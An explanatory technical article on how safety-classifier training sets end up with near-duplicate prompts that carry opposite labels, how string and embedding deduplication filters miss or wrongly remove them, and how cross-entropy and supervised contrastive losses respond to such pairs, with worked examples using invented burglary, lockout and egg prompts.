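# Near-duplicate safety training examples with different labels, and how they are pruned

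## Safety training sets, duplicates and contrastive training

A guard classifier is a separate model that labels the text going into or coming out of an AI assistant as safe or unsafe. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a typical input guard, which scores a user's prompt before the assistant receives it. The application then lets the prompt through, blocks it or passes it to a human reviewer. Other guards also check the assistant's replies.

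Developers train guards on labeled texts, and the larger training sets contain millions of examples. Many of these examples differ in wording but not in meaning. Most of these near-duplicates are merely redundant, but some have opposite labels, and a guard can fit both labels only by learning an incidental difference in wording. One proposed remedy is pruning, which means removing examples from a training set before training.

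Four invented prompts show why this is harder than it sounds.

| Name | Prompt | Label in the set | Is the label right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary prompt | How do I break into a house while the owners are away? | Unsafe | Yes |
| Paraphrase | Ways of getting inside somebody else's home uninvited during their holiday | Safe | No |
| Lockout prompt | How do I break into my own house while the keys are inside? | Safe | Yes |
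| Egg prompt | How long should I boil an egg? | Safe | Yes |

The burglary prompt and the paraphrase share no words but ask for the same thing. They are semantic duplicates, which are texts that have the same meaning regardless of wording. Under any single policy, at most one of their two labels can be right, so the second prompt is a mislabelled paraphrase. The lockout prompt repeats nine of the burglary prompt's twelve words, but its label and the burglary prompt's label are both correct because the right label depends on whose house it is. Two similar texts form a contrast pair when they differ in a detail that justifies different labels.

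A developer who finds the mislabelled paraphrase should correct or remove it. Removing the lockout prompt would be a mistake, since it may be the only example in the set that stops the guard from treating the words "break into" as sufficient evidence of a crime. Developers also write such examples on purpose. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2025) describes pairing "How to make a bomb" with "How to make a cake" so that the verb would not predict the label. These two prompts are a looser match than the burglary and lockout prompts because they share only a sentence pattern. HaloGuard's training set also contains benign twins of harmful prompts.

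### Where the examples come from

Developers usually start a training set by pooling published datasets. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes a guard whose training data combines 208,000 queries from more than 55 public datasets. *Shieldstral* (2026) reports 45.2 million text samples from open sources, including examples of toxicity, hate speech and jailbreaks (prompts that try to get an assistant to break its safety rules). Public datasets can also overlap. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) trained detectors on one dataset and tested them on another, and found that two of their four datasets, WildGuardMix and WildJailbreak, shared prompts.

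The Qwen3Guard set holds more than 1.19 million examples, some with human labels and some synthetic. To produce the synthetic ones, the Qwen Team collected seed prompts for each category of harm, had language models write similar ones, and then translated them into 15 more languages. Each of these steps can turn one request into several. To balance the classes, Shieldstral's recipe deliberately repeats examples of harmful content, each time with a newly worded instruction and question. *SEA-Guard* (2026), which describes a guard for Southeast Asian languages, warns that synthetic safety sets often contain near-duplicates with a repetitive structure, with safe examples phrased as questions and harmful ones as commands.

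### How one meaning gets two labels

The simplest cause of conflicting labels is disagreement between annotators. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) distinguishes three sources of disagreement. An annotator may misunderstand the task or carry it out badly. The policy may be vague, leaving it unclear whether "uninvited" in the paraphrase covers a friend planning a surprise party. Or the annotators may hold different values, in which case neither has made a mistake. Better quality control helps only with disagreements of the first kind.

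In *Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues, 2026), people relabeled 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix. Their labels, reduced to safe or harmful, matched the original ones for 72% of prompts. Where several annotators judged the same prompt, their agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The prompts were chosen because an ensemble of classifiers had been unsure about them, so the 28% disagreement rate is not a reliable estimate for the whole dataset. Still, pairs like burglary and lockout are likely to be found among such hard cases. Labels can also differ when annotators are given a clear rule. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, annotators saw the relevant safety rule next to each text and decided only whether the text broke it. Their individual judgments matched the benchmark's model-generated labels 81.6% of the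 time, and 72.6% for assistant replies written to be near the boundary.

Some labels are wrong because they were meant to apply to something other than the text they are attached to. BeaverTails, a widely used collection, labels each question together with its answer, so the same question can be safe with one answer and unsafe with another, as Qiu and Li point out. If the paraphrase of the burglar's question came with a polite refusal, the pair would rightly be labeled "safe". But if a later pipeline kept the question and dropped the answer, the question alone would carry that label. Oesterling and colleagues describe a related error, in which annotators who should judge only the reply judge the whole exchange.

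Merging datasets can create label conflicts even when each dataset is labeled consistently, because they may follow different policies. Qwen3Guard's test scores illustrate this. The model has a middle label, "controversial", which a user can count as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On the OpenAI Moderation benchmark, the largest version has an F1 score of 68.8 in strict mode and 81.3 in loose mode; on the Aegis benchmark, it scores 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. (F1 combines the share of unsafe texts caught with the share of flagged texts that were unsafe.) The two benchmarks draw the line between safe and unsafe in different places, so a training set that pooled them would contain borderline requests under both labels.

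Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) encountered the problem in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* when they merged samples from nine datasets. They discarded the old labels and asked three language models from different companies for new ones. The three models did not fully agree on 12,327 of 32,460 samples (38%). That figure overstates their disagreement about safety, because the models also had to name the same categories of harm, so two models that both answered "unsafe" could still count as disagreeing.

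Whether an example is mislabelled depends on the policy used to judge it. Astroware AI, the company behind HaloGuard, reviewed 1,420 cases in which its guard and public benchmarks disagreed, and judged the benchmark's label wrong in 51.5% of them. One of these was "Tell me a joke about men", which the benchmark had marked harmful. A company that judges by its own written policy will tend to find other people's labels wrong, so the figure partly reflects how much the two policies differ. Whoever merges training data has to choose one policy before deciding which of two conflicting labels is wrong.

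Models also introduce errors. A language model asked to translate a harmful prompt may refuse, and the pipeline may store the refusal under the label "harmful"; *HaloGuard 1.0* lists this among the failures its checks have to catch. A translation may also soften a request until the old label no longer fits. Models that assign labels make mistakes too. The Qwen Team's voting scheme for automatic labels scored above 0.9 in F1 against human labels, which is good but leaves many errors in a set of a million. In *Protect* (2025), which describes a guard model for businesses, a stronger model reviewed the labels and changed about 21% of them, mostly by clearing text wrongly marked as a violation.

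Pinneri and Louizos (2025) give evidence in *Guarding the Meaning* that a model's safety verdict can depend on phrasing alone. They generated paraphrases of assistant replies and scored them with six open guard models. One guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." a score of 0.41, which counts as unsafe. When a guard was confident that the original reply was unsafe, at least one paraphrase flipped the verdict to safe in 36% to 75% of cases, depending on the guard. When it was confident that the original was safe, a paraphrase flipped the verdict to unsafe in less than 1% of cases. Some rates are as round as 50.00% and 75.00%, which suggests that few replies fell in the unsafe group, so the exact rates deserve little weight. If a labelling model behaves like these guards, it will mostly make the error in the table above,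 labelling a paraphrase of an unsafe request as safe.

### Embeddings, gradients and the contrastive loss

Finding such pairs, or studying their effect on training, requires a measure of how close two texts are in meaning. An encoder is a model that turns a text into an embedding, a long list of numbers (a vector). Texts with similar meanings tend to have embeddings that lie close together. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A good encoder should give the burglary prompt a high similarity to its paraphrase and a low similarity to the egg prompt.

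A cross-label near-duplicate is a pair of training examples whose embeddings are closer than a chosen threshold and whose labels differ. A burglary request and a paraphrase of it with a different label should qualify. A burglary request and a lockout request with different labels probably would too, since they share a topic and most of their words. The similarity score therefore only identifies candidates, and a person or another model still has to decide which pairs contain labeling errors.

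Finding contradictory labels also depends on what is embedded. *Shieldstral* gives its guard a question along with the content, so the same content may appear twice, correctly labeled "yes" for a question about violence and "no" for a question about kidnapping. A search that embedded only the content would wrongly flag these labels as contradictory.

For each training example, a loss function measures how far the model's output is from the desired one. The gradient of that loss gives, for every parameter of the model, how the loss would change if the parameter increased slightly. Each training step moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Two examples are in gradient conflict when their gradients have a negative inner product, which means that a small training step on one raises the loss on the other. The burglary prompt and its paraphrase are likely to conflict,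 because a model that represents them almost identically is pushed towards "unsafe" by one and towards "safe" by the other.

A contrastive loss acts directly on the embeddings, pulling examples with the same label together and pushing examples with different labels apart. The example being adjusted is the anchor, those it is pulled towards are positives, and those it is pushed away from are negatives. If the burglary prompt is the anchor, its positives are other unsafe prompts, and its three companions in the table are all negatives. The egg prompt is already far away, so it needs little adjustment. Pushing the lockout prompt away is useful because the encoder can do it only by representing whose house it is. The paraphrase doesn't differ from the anchor in any way that bears on safety, so the encoder must either fail to separate the two or separate them by something irrelevant, such as the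 word "holiday".

Qiu and Li fine-tuned a sentence encoder on pairs of prompts with a contrastive loss, which grows whenever a harmful–benign pair is more similar than a same-label pair. Their detector then compares a new prompt with typical harmful and benign embeddings, and its accuracy rose by 9.1 to 18.0 percentage points across four benchmarks. One benchmark was WildGuardMix, the dataset whose hard prompts Ferrao and colleagues relabelled. Contrastive training worked despite any conflicting labels in that dataset, but this result does not show how much better it would have worked without them.

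In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) combine a contrastive loss with ordinary classification and define positives more narrowly. They rewrite each of 1,000 safety cases from public datasets in several forms, including a prompt, a reply, a conversation and a log of an AI agent's actions. The loss pulls together only versions of the same case with the same label, and treats everything else in the batch as a negative. If two of the source cases happened to be paraphrases of each other, the loss would therefore push them apart even when their labels agreed.

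Many guard models are trained without a contrastive loss. Shieldstral, HaloGuard and the generative version of Qwen3Guard learn to output the right label as text through standard next-token training. (*Shieldstral* describes samples as "contrastive", but the word refers to how the data pairs content with questions.) Contradictory labels can hurt these models too, though through a different mechanism, and findings about contrastive training do not necessarily apply to them.

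### Three claims

The case for pruning rests on three claims. The first is that filters that compare characters miss paraphrases with conflicting labels. Such filters are standard. *CuratorKIT* (2026), a toolkit for preparing training data, includes one that compares short runs of characters, along with a filter for exact copies and another based on embeddings. Among the four prompts, a character filter finds almost no shared text between the burglary and paraphrase prompts. It is far more likely to flag the burglary and lockout prompts, even though that pair is worth keeping.

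The second claim is that near-duplicates with different labels disturb contrastive training enough to matter. The definitions alone make it plausible that these examples pull in opposite directions. We need theory and measurement to determine whether the effect is large and whether it differs between mislabelled paraphrases and contrast pairs.

The third claim is that a guard trained on the pruned set makes fewer mistakes than one trained on the full set. This does not follow from the first two claims. A rule that deletes every cross-label near-duplicate deletes the lockout prompt along with the paraphrase, and losing the lockout prompt could do more harm than removing the paraphrase does good. Relabelling is an alternative to pruning that would keep the paraphrase and mark it unsafe.

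## Tests of duplicate detectors: what character matching and embeddings each miss

A character filter may miss paraphrases, depending on how it scores a pair of texts. The common scoring methods are simple enough to work through by hand on the four example prompts.

### How character matching works

Exact hashing is the most basic method. A hash function turns a text into a short fingerprint, and identical texts always get the same one, so a program can find copies by looking for repeated fingerprints. *CuratorKIT*, the toolkit by Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), normalises each text and then applies the hash function SHA-256. Texts that still differ after normalising get unrelated fingerprints, so this method cannot detect that they are similar.

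Edit distance, which allows for small differences, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other. The edits can be to characters or to words. *Assessing the Performance Gap Between Lexical and Semantic Models for Information Retrieval* (2025), which compares search methods for legal texts, counts word edits. Turning the burglary prompt into the lockout prompt takes four word edits, while turning it into the paraphrase takes twelve, which amounts to writing a new sentence.

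Jaccard overlap ignores most of the word order. A program cuts each text into a set of overlapping runs of n characters or words, called n-grams. The overlap J is the number of n-grams in both texts divided by the number in either. In lower case and without punctuation, the burglary prompt has 51 different three-character runs (spaces count as characters) and the lockout prompt has 55. They share 39, so J = 39 / (51 + 55 − 39) = 39/67, or 0.58. The paraphrase has 67 runs and shares five with the burglary prompt, so J = 5/113, or 0.04.

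| Compared with the burglary prompt | Paraphrase | Lockout prompt | Egg prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word edits needed | 12 | 4 | 11 |
| J, single words | 0 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| J, runs of 3 characters | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.07 |
| J, runs of 5 characters | 0 | 0.43 | 0 |
| J, runs of 3 words | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |
| J, runs of 5 words | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |

The egg prompt scores higher than the paraphrase on three of these measures because it also begins with "How" and contains "I". Any cut-off on those measures that flags the paraphrase would therefore also flag the egg prompt.

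Computing J for every pair is slow, since a million texts form about 500 billion pairs. MinHash is faster because it replaces each set of n-grams with a short list of numbers. A hash function gives each n-gram an effectively random number, and the program keeps the smallest number for each text. Two texts have the same smallest number when the lowest-numbered n-gram in their combined sets belongs to both. Every n-gram in the combined set is equally likely to be the lowest, so this happens with probability J. The program repeats this with k hash functions, and the share of matching minimums estimates J with a standard error of √(J(1 − J)/k). *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a cleaned collection of Somali web pages, uses 64 hash functions, which gives a standard error of about 0.06 at J = 0.5.

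Banding removes the need to compare every pair of lists. The program divides each list into b bands of r numbers and treats two texts as a candidate pair only if they agree on a whole band. Shenoy, Kuo and colleagues (2017), in *Deduplication in a massive clinical note dataset*, derive the probability in four steps:

1. All r numbers in a given band agree with probability J^r.
2. At least one number in that band differs with probability 1 − J^r.
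3. Every one of the b bands contains a difference with probability (1 − J^r)^b.
4. At least one band agrees completely with probability 1 − (1 − J^r)^b.

With 20 bands of 20 numbers, a pair at J = 0.85 becomes a candidate with probability 0.55. At J = 0.95 the probability is above 0.999, and at J = 0.1 it is almost zero. A steeper and more reliable cut-off requires more hash functions. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) used 9,000, in 450 bands of 20, to catch nearly all pairs at J = 0.8.

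When prompts are compared by three-character runs, the 20-by-20 setting gives the burglary and lockout prompts about 1 chance in 2,500 of becoming a candidate pair. The 16 bands of 4 in *SomaliWeb v1* would raise that to 86%, but the paraphrase would still have only about 1 chance in 16,000. That pipeline then computes J exactly and acts only on pairs at 0.80 or above, so it would leave all of these prompts in place.

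At ordinary settings, a character filter misses the labelling error but also keeps the useful contrast pair. Lowering the cut-off to catch paraphrases is risky because the filter removes the lockout prompt first, at 0.58, then the egg prompt, and only then the paraphrase.

### Tests on known duplicates

Real paraphrases usually keep some of the original wording. *HaloMark* (2026), a proposal for watermarking embeddings, tested a MinHash check on 200 passages from a search dataset. The check compared five-character runs, with a cut-off of 0.70. It matched every lightly edited passage to its original but rejected 92% of paraphrases, even though the paraphraser had four attempts at each passage and only the most successful one counted. Mean Jaccard similarity (J) was 0.86 for the light edits and 0.30 for the paraphrases.

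In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) tested filters on naturally occurring duplicates. They studied contamination, in which a model's training data includes questions later used to test it. They embedded a sample of the pretraining data and all of the later training data of Olmo 3, a language model with public training data. For each problem in two programming benchmarks, they retrieved the training texts with the highest cosine similarity and had a language model judge whether each was a duplicate of the problem. They then ran AI developers' published filters and some standard ones on the confirmed pairs.

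| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character match (GPT-4) | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| 13-gram overlap (GPT-3) | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3's full pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| MinHash at J ≥ 0.8, with 13-gram containment | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| All tested filters combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

There were 1,150 confirmed CodeForces pairs, so the MinHash filter removed exactly one.

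These numbers overstate how badly string filters handle paraphrases, because Spiesberger and colleagues use "duplicate" broadly. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of a sample of the MBPP pairs, the two texts posed different problems that the same algorithm solves, which nobody would expect a string filter to catch. Only 10% and 19%, respectively, were ordinary paraphrases in the same language. However, about 176 of the CodeForces pairs were nearly word-for-word restatements, and all the filters together removed 125 pairs of any kind, so they missed at least 50 near-copies.

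The test also cannot measure how many duplicates an embedding search misses, because its pairs came from an embedding search. Spiesberger and colleagues partly address this gap with a second comparison, using duplicates they had language models write. In most cases, cosine similarity separated these duplicates better than n-gram overlap, Jaccard overlap of tokens, or a measure based on the longest shared sequence of words. They published this result as plots, without a summary score.

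Accurately measuring how many duplicates a detector misses requires a collection in which people have found every duplicate. Silcock, D'Amico-Wong and colleagues built one, NEWS-COPY, from old American newspapers, which often printed the same wire story within a day or two of each other (*Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale*). It has 27,210 articles and 122,876 duplicate pairs. For the evaluation set, annotators checked every front-page article from four randomly chosen days, including those that had seemed to have no duplicate. The adjusted Rand index below compares each method's groups of duplicates with the annotators' groups, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

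| Method | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| General-purpose sentence encoder, no further training | 70 |
| MinHash | 73.7 |
| Exact n-gram overlap | 75.0 |
| Encoder trained on labelled duplicates | 91.5 |
| The same, with a second model rereading the closest pairs | 93.7 |

The MinHash baseline used only ten hash functions, so its estimate of J was rough. The imprecision explains little of the gap, since computing the overlap exactly added just 1.3 points.

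The encoder did worse than hashing until Silcock and colleagues trained it with a contrastive loss. About two thirds of the negative pairs in training were hard ones, meaning articles that resembled each other but came from different sources. A developer who cleans a safety dataset with an off-the-shelf encoder therefore can't count on a score of 91.5. The duplicates also differed from safety paraphrases because they had been changed by scanning errors and cuts to save space, not deliberately reworded. Even so, the average word 3-gram overlap between true duplicates was only 0.30.

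Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, show why missed paraphrases matter. They had a language model reword test questions until an overlap filter no longer flagged them. In one arithmetic question, ducks that "lay 16 eggs per day" became ducks that "produce 16 eggs each day". Because they kept only rewordings that got through, the experiment doesn't measure how often a filter fails. But training on the reworded arithmetic questions raised a Llama 2 model's accuracy on the originals from 28.7% to 95.3%, close to the 100% it reached by training on the originals. If guards learn in a similar way, a mislabelled paraphrase of the burglary prompt would teach a guard the wrong answer to the original too.

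Some developers use string matching only as a first pass. In *DECOMPOSERL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) found that MinHash at a cut-off of 0.7 missed paraphrased claims in their fact-checking data, so they added an embedding search. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), which describes a system for writing formal proofs, gives the same reason for comparing embeddings of mathematical problems.

String filters are still worth running, because many real duplicates have nearly the same wording. In *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), exact matching marked 5.81% of 13,197 real chatbot prompts as duplicates, and MinHash at a strict cut-off of 0.9 marked 31.32%. A safety dataset that pools real prompts may contain many near-copies, and if two of them have different labels, a string filter can find the conflict with little compute.

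### Where embeddings fail

An embedding search that finds the paraphrase will probably bring up the lockout prompt as well.

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Safe-Embed*, measured how close safe and unsafe prompts can be. They had GPT-4 turn each of 939 unsafe prompts into five safe ones by changing a small part of it. For each of 11 encoders, they recorded the cosine similarity between each unsafe prompt and the closest of its five safe edits.

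Raw similarities are hard to compare between encoders, because some give almost any two texts a high score. Kim and colleagues estimated the average similarity m of random pairs of prompts and rescaled each similarity c to (c − m)/(1 − m), so that random pairs average 0 and identical pairs score 1. The closest safe edits averaged between 0.57 and 0.73 on this scale. Reversing the formula gives the raw similarities in the third column of this table, which covers four of the encoders.

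| Encoder | Random pair | Closest safe edit, raw | Closest safe edit, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sup-SimCSE | 0.19 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| ST5-Base | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.13 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| LLM2vec-Mistral | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.57 |

A cut-off chosen for one encoder can be useless for another. If the cut-off were a cosine similarity of 0.7, the average random pair would score above it with ST5-Base, and the average safe edit would score below it with text-embedding-3-large.

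GPT-4's edits often changed the prompts more than one would expect from its instructions. For example, one unsafe prompt is about how to cause a human the most pain, and one of its edits is about effective ways to manage pain. Real contrast pairs, which differ by a word or two, may well be closer than these averages. Kim and colleagues also did not measure unsafe paraphrases of the same prompts, so their figures show that safe edits stay close to the originals, but not whether they are closer than paraphrases.

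They did test 250 hand-written pairs from XSTest, a benchmark of safe prompts that look unsafe. The encoders separated some kinds of pair much better than others. On the rescaled measure, pairs averaged 0.36 when the difference depended on figurative language, 0.42 when it depended on a word with two meanings, and 0.59 when it was only in context, such as stealing a car in real life or in a video game. The lockout prompt resembles this last kind, since the action is the same and only the circumstances make it harmless.

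The comparison with paraphrases comes from *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026), which tested nine configurations of seven encoders on short instructions and hypotheses, none of them safety prompts. Frias paired each text with variants that kept or reversed its meaning and shared much or little of its wording. People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restate it by replacing most of the words. In Frias's material, natural reversals had a word-level J of about 0.72 with the original, and full restatements had about 0.06. The lockout prompt (0.56) and the paraphrase (0) follow the same pattern.

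Frias scored the encoders by AUROC, here the probability that a pair with the same meaning gets a higher cosine than a pair with opposite meanings. Guessing gives 0.5. When Frias compared natural reversals with full restatements, AUROC was exactly 0 in 13 of 18 tests and at most 0.04 in the rest, so the encoders almost always placed the reversal closer to the original. In a separate set of texts, two instructions that matched except for their openings, "Withhold the study drug" and "Administer the study drug", had a cosine of 0.96.

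Encoders do register meaning, however. When Frias compared only pairs with similar amounts of shared wording, AUROC ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. In a direct comparison of reversals with paraphrases that kept most of the original words, the two best encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90. But wording affects the score more than meaning does, and a search over a real dataset cannot hold wording constant. The best threshold for pairs with more shared wording differed from the best one for pairs with less by 0.11 to 0.56, so no single threshold suits both.

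If safety prompts behave the same way, an embedding search will rank the lockout prompt above the paraphrase, just as the character filter did. A developer who deleted every match above a high cosine similarity would lose the contrast pair and keep the mislabelled paraphrase. Frias saw something similar with a widely used filter for redundant documents. At its default cut-off of 0.95, the filter dropped the disagreeing text 20% to 90% of the time. The experiment was small, with ten pairs for each combination of meaning and wording in each task, and one annotator labelled them all, so I trust the direction of the result more than its size.

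Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, attribute the effect to how encoders learn. An encoder learns a word's meaning from the words around it, and opposites such as "withhold" and "administer" appear in much the same contexts.

Matches from newer and larger encoders still need a second check. *SPARTA* (2025), which tests image models with reworded instructions, used Qwen3-Embedding-8B to filter machine-written paraphrases. At its similarity cut-off of 0.825, only 67% of the pairs that passed were real paraphrases. Spiesberger and colleagues used llama-embed-nemotron-8B and found that 60% to 85% of pairs above 0.8 were duplicates under their broad definition.

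A high cosine similarity doesn't show whether two examples should have the same label, so someone has to read each pair, though language models can do much of that reading. The language model that Spiesberger and colleagues used as a judge accepted as duplicates at most 5.5% of the pairs that people had marked as non-duplicates, but it also missed 30% of one class of true CodeForces duplicates. Smaller models may be less dependable. Frias tested one trained to detect contradictions, and its AUROC fell from 0.83 on the first set of texts to 0.53 on a set written separately. Both tests covered only whether two texts meant the same, and a judge for safety data would also need the labelling policy.

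## Theory: what a contrastive loss does with two close texts that carry different labels

Suppose no detector catches the mislabelled paraphrase, so a guard model trains on both the burglary prompt, labelled unsafe, and its paraphrase, labelled safe. The amount of damage depends on the loss function. Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, is the simpler case, and guard models trained without a contrastive loss use some version of it.

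### Cross-entropy

If a guard's encoder is frozen, training changes only the linear classifier on top of it. The encoder turns a text into an embedding h, and the classifier computes the probability that the text is unsafe, p = 1/(1 + e^(−w·h)), where w is a vector of weights. The label y is 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. The loss is −ln p for an unsafe example and −ln(1 − p) for a safe one. Its gradient with respect to w is (p − y)h, the prediction error times the embedding.

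A second example, with embedding h′, has the gradient (p′ − y′)h′. The inner product of the two gradients is

(p − y)(p′ − y′) h·h′

The first factor is negative for an unsafe example, and the second is positive for a safe one. The product is therefore negative when the labels differ and the embeddings are similar, which is the definition of gradient conflict. For example, if the guard gives both prompts p = 0.7 and their unit-length embeddings have a cosine of 0.95, the product is −0.3 × 0.7 × 0.95, or −0.20.

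Conflict of this kind is normal. The burglary and lockout prompts conflict too, and so does the egg prompt if its similarity to the burglary prompt is above zero. As long as the classifier can satisfy both labels, the errors shrink towards zero and the conflict fades. (In a full network the encoder changes as well, so only measurement can show whether real gradients follow this formula.)

Training cannot resolve the conflict between two identical texts with opposite labels. Since h = h′, the classifier must give both the same p, and the sum of their losses, −ln p − ln(1 − p), is lowest at p = 0.5. Each text then has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69, and the two gradients, −0.5h and 0.5h, cancel. The loss is a convex function of w, so any local minimum is also a global minimum, and gradient descent with small enough steps converges to p = 0.5. The pair creates a loss floor, a level below which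 training cannot reduce the loss, but it does not make training diverge.

For a larger group of copies, the predicted probability of unsafe, p, settles at the proportion of copies labelled unsafe. With nine copies labelled unsafe and one labelled safe, p ends at 0.9 and the average loss at 0.33. A guard that blocks everything above 0.5 still blocks all ten, including the one labelled safe.

A classifier can still give different labels to texts that are close but not identical, though the closer they are, the longer its weight vector w must be. To give the burglary prompt p = 0.9 and the paraphrase p = 0.1, w·h must exceed w·h′ by 2 ln 9, or 4.39. Two unit vectors with cosine s lie √(2 − 2s) apart, so w needs a length of at least 4.39/√(2 − 2s). This minimum is 3.1 for unrelated texts (s = 0), 13.9 at s = 0.95 and 31 at s = 0.99.

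The shortest vector w that fits both labels points along h − h′, which here is an incidental difference such as the word "holiday". The guard then treats that difference as evidence about whether other prompts are safe. If a third prompt is slightly closer to the paraphrase's wording, with a cosine of −0.1 to a w of length 13.9, its odds of being classed as unsafe fall by a factor of four.

### The supervised contrastive loss

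The standard contrastive loss for labelled data comes from Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, who developed it for images. For an anchor i in a batch of examples, it is

L_i = −(1/|P|) Σ_p ln [ e^(z_i·z_p/τ) / Σ_a e^(z_i·z_a/τ) ]

Here z is an embedding scaled to length 1, so z_i·z_a is a cosine similarity. The first sum runs over the anchor's |P| positives, and the second runs over every example in the batch except the anchor. Lowering the temperature τ magnifies differences in similarity.

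The fraction inside the logarithm is the positive's softmax share. Every other example in the batch has a share too, and the shares add up to 1. Writing q for a share, the gradient with respect to the anchor's embedding is

(1/τ) [ Σ_p (q_p − 1/|P|) z_p + Σ_n q_n z_n ]

where n runs over the negatives. Training moves the embedding against the gradient, so each negative pushes the anchor away in proportion to its share.

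For example, the burglary prompt might be the anchor, with one positive at similarity 0.60, thirty negatives at 0.10 and a temperature of 0.1. The positive contributes e^6 = 403 to the denominator, and the negatives together contribute 30e = 82, so the loss is ln(485/403), or 0.18. If the mislabelled paraphrase is added as another negative, at similarity 0.95, it contributes e^9.5 = 13,360, about 96% of the new total, and the loss rises to 3.54. The share from the thirty ordinary negatives falls from 17% to 0.6%.

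The temperature makes a large difference to the result:

| Temperature | Paraphrase's share | Loss without it | Loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 0.001 | 7.00 |
| 0.1 | 96% | 0.18 | 3.54 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 2.49 | 2.64 |

Khosla and colleagues used a temperature of 0.1 for all their results, so the middle row is a realistic setting. The loss depends only on similarities and labels, so a lockout prompt with a similarity of 0.95 would produce the same numbers.

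The assumption of a single positive matters. Animesh and Chandraker (2023) point out in *Tuned Contrastive Learning* that a close negative's share of the weight shrinks as the batch and the number of positives grow. A guard with only two labels has many positives for each prompt. In a balanced batch of 256, the burglary prompt would have 127. If the positives have a similarity of 0.60 to the prompt, the ordinary negatives 0.10 and the paraphrase 0.95, the paraphrase gets 21% of the weight and raises the loss from 4.85 to 5.08. Most of that loss is unavoidable, because the 127 positives must split the weight, which puts the minimum at about ln 127 = 4.84. Once training has raised the positives to 0.95 as well, the paraphrase gets less than 1% of the weight.

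The label also makes little difference at the start. If the paraphrase carried the correct label, its share would still be 21%, and the gradient formula would subtract only 1/127, leaving a push of about 20%. The loss briefly drives the anchor away from a correctly labelled duplicate almost as hard as from a mislabelled one, because it moves all positives toward the same distance from the anchor. As the other positives get as close as the correct duplicate, the push on that duplicate disappears.

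The more alarming figures in the first calculation therefore apply to losses with few positives, such as UniGuard's, whose only positives are other versions of the same safety case. Animesh and Chandraker treat the shrinking share as a defect and propose a modified loss that increases it. Their loss raised accuracy on the image dataset CIFAR-100 from 79.1% to 79.8%. On data with wrong labels, the same change would give mislabelled paraphrases more weight.

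### Why the push fades for the closest texts

The program scales the encoder's output vector to length 1, so only changes in its direction affect the loss. The gradient above leaves out this scaling and lets the embedding move in any direction. If the negative points almost the same way as the anchor, moving the anchor directly away from it mostly shortens the anchor's vector, and the scaling undoes that. Only the part of the negative at right angles to the anchor changes the anchor's direction, and that part has length √(1 − s²).

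Multiplying this factor by the softmax share gives the relative push on the anchor. For the batch with one positive, the paraphrase's push varies with its similarity like this:

| Similarity s | Softmax share | √(1 − s²) | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.6% | 0.99 | 0.006 |
| 0.60 | 45% | 0.80 | 0.36 |
| 0.80 | 86% | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| 0.95 | 96% | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| 0.99 | 98% | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 0.999 | 98% | 0.04 | 0.04 |
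| 1 | 98% | 0 | 0 |

The push separating the two texts is strongest at a similarity near 0.77 and vanishes at 1, although the loss itself keeps rising up to 1. At 0.95, the push from the paraphrase is still about 1,500 times as strong as the push from any one ordinary negative in the same batch. Normalising the embeddings weakens the push at 0.95 but does not remove it. For near-copies at 0.999, little of the push is left.

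Khosla and colleagues derived the commonly cited property that a contrastive loss concentrates on hard negatives, meaning negatives close to the anchor. Their derivation covers hard negatives with a similarity near 0 and easy ones near −1. It does not extend to negatives with a similarity near 1, where their formula contains the vanishing factor.

Draganov, Vadgama and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Importance of Embedding Norms in Self-Supervised Learning* that when training pulls together two embeddings of length ρ (before scaling), one step with learning rate γ raises their cosine similarity s by less than 2γ(1 − s²)/ρ². To a first approximation, the same formula applies when training pushes two embeddings apart, so a pair at 0.99 separates about 32 times more slowly than a pair at 0.60. They also showed that every such step lengthens the embeddings, which makes later steps smaller.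 In their simulation, the longest embeddings lay in the most crowded regions, where near-duplicates are by definition.

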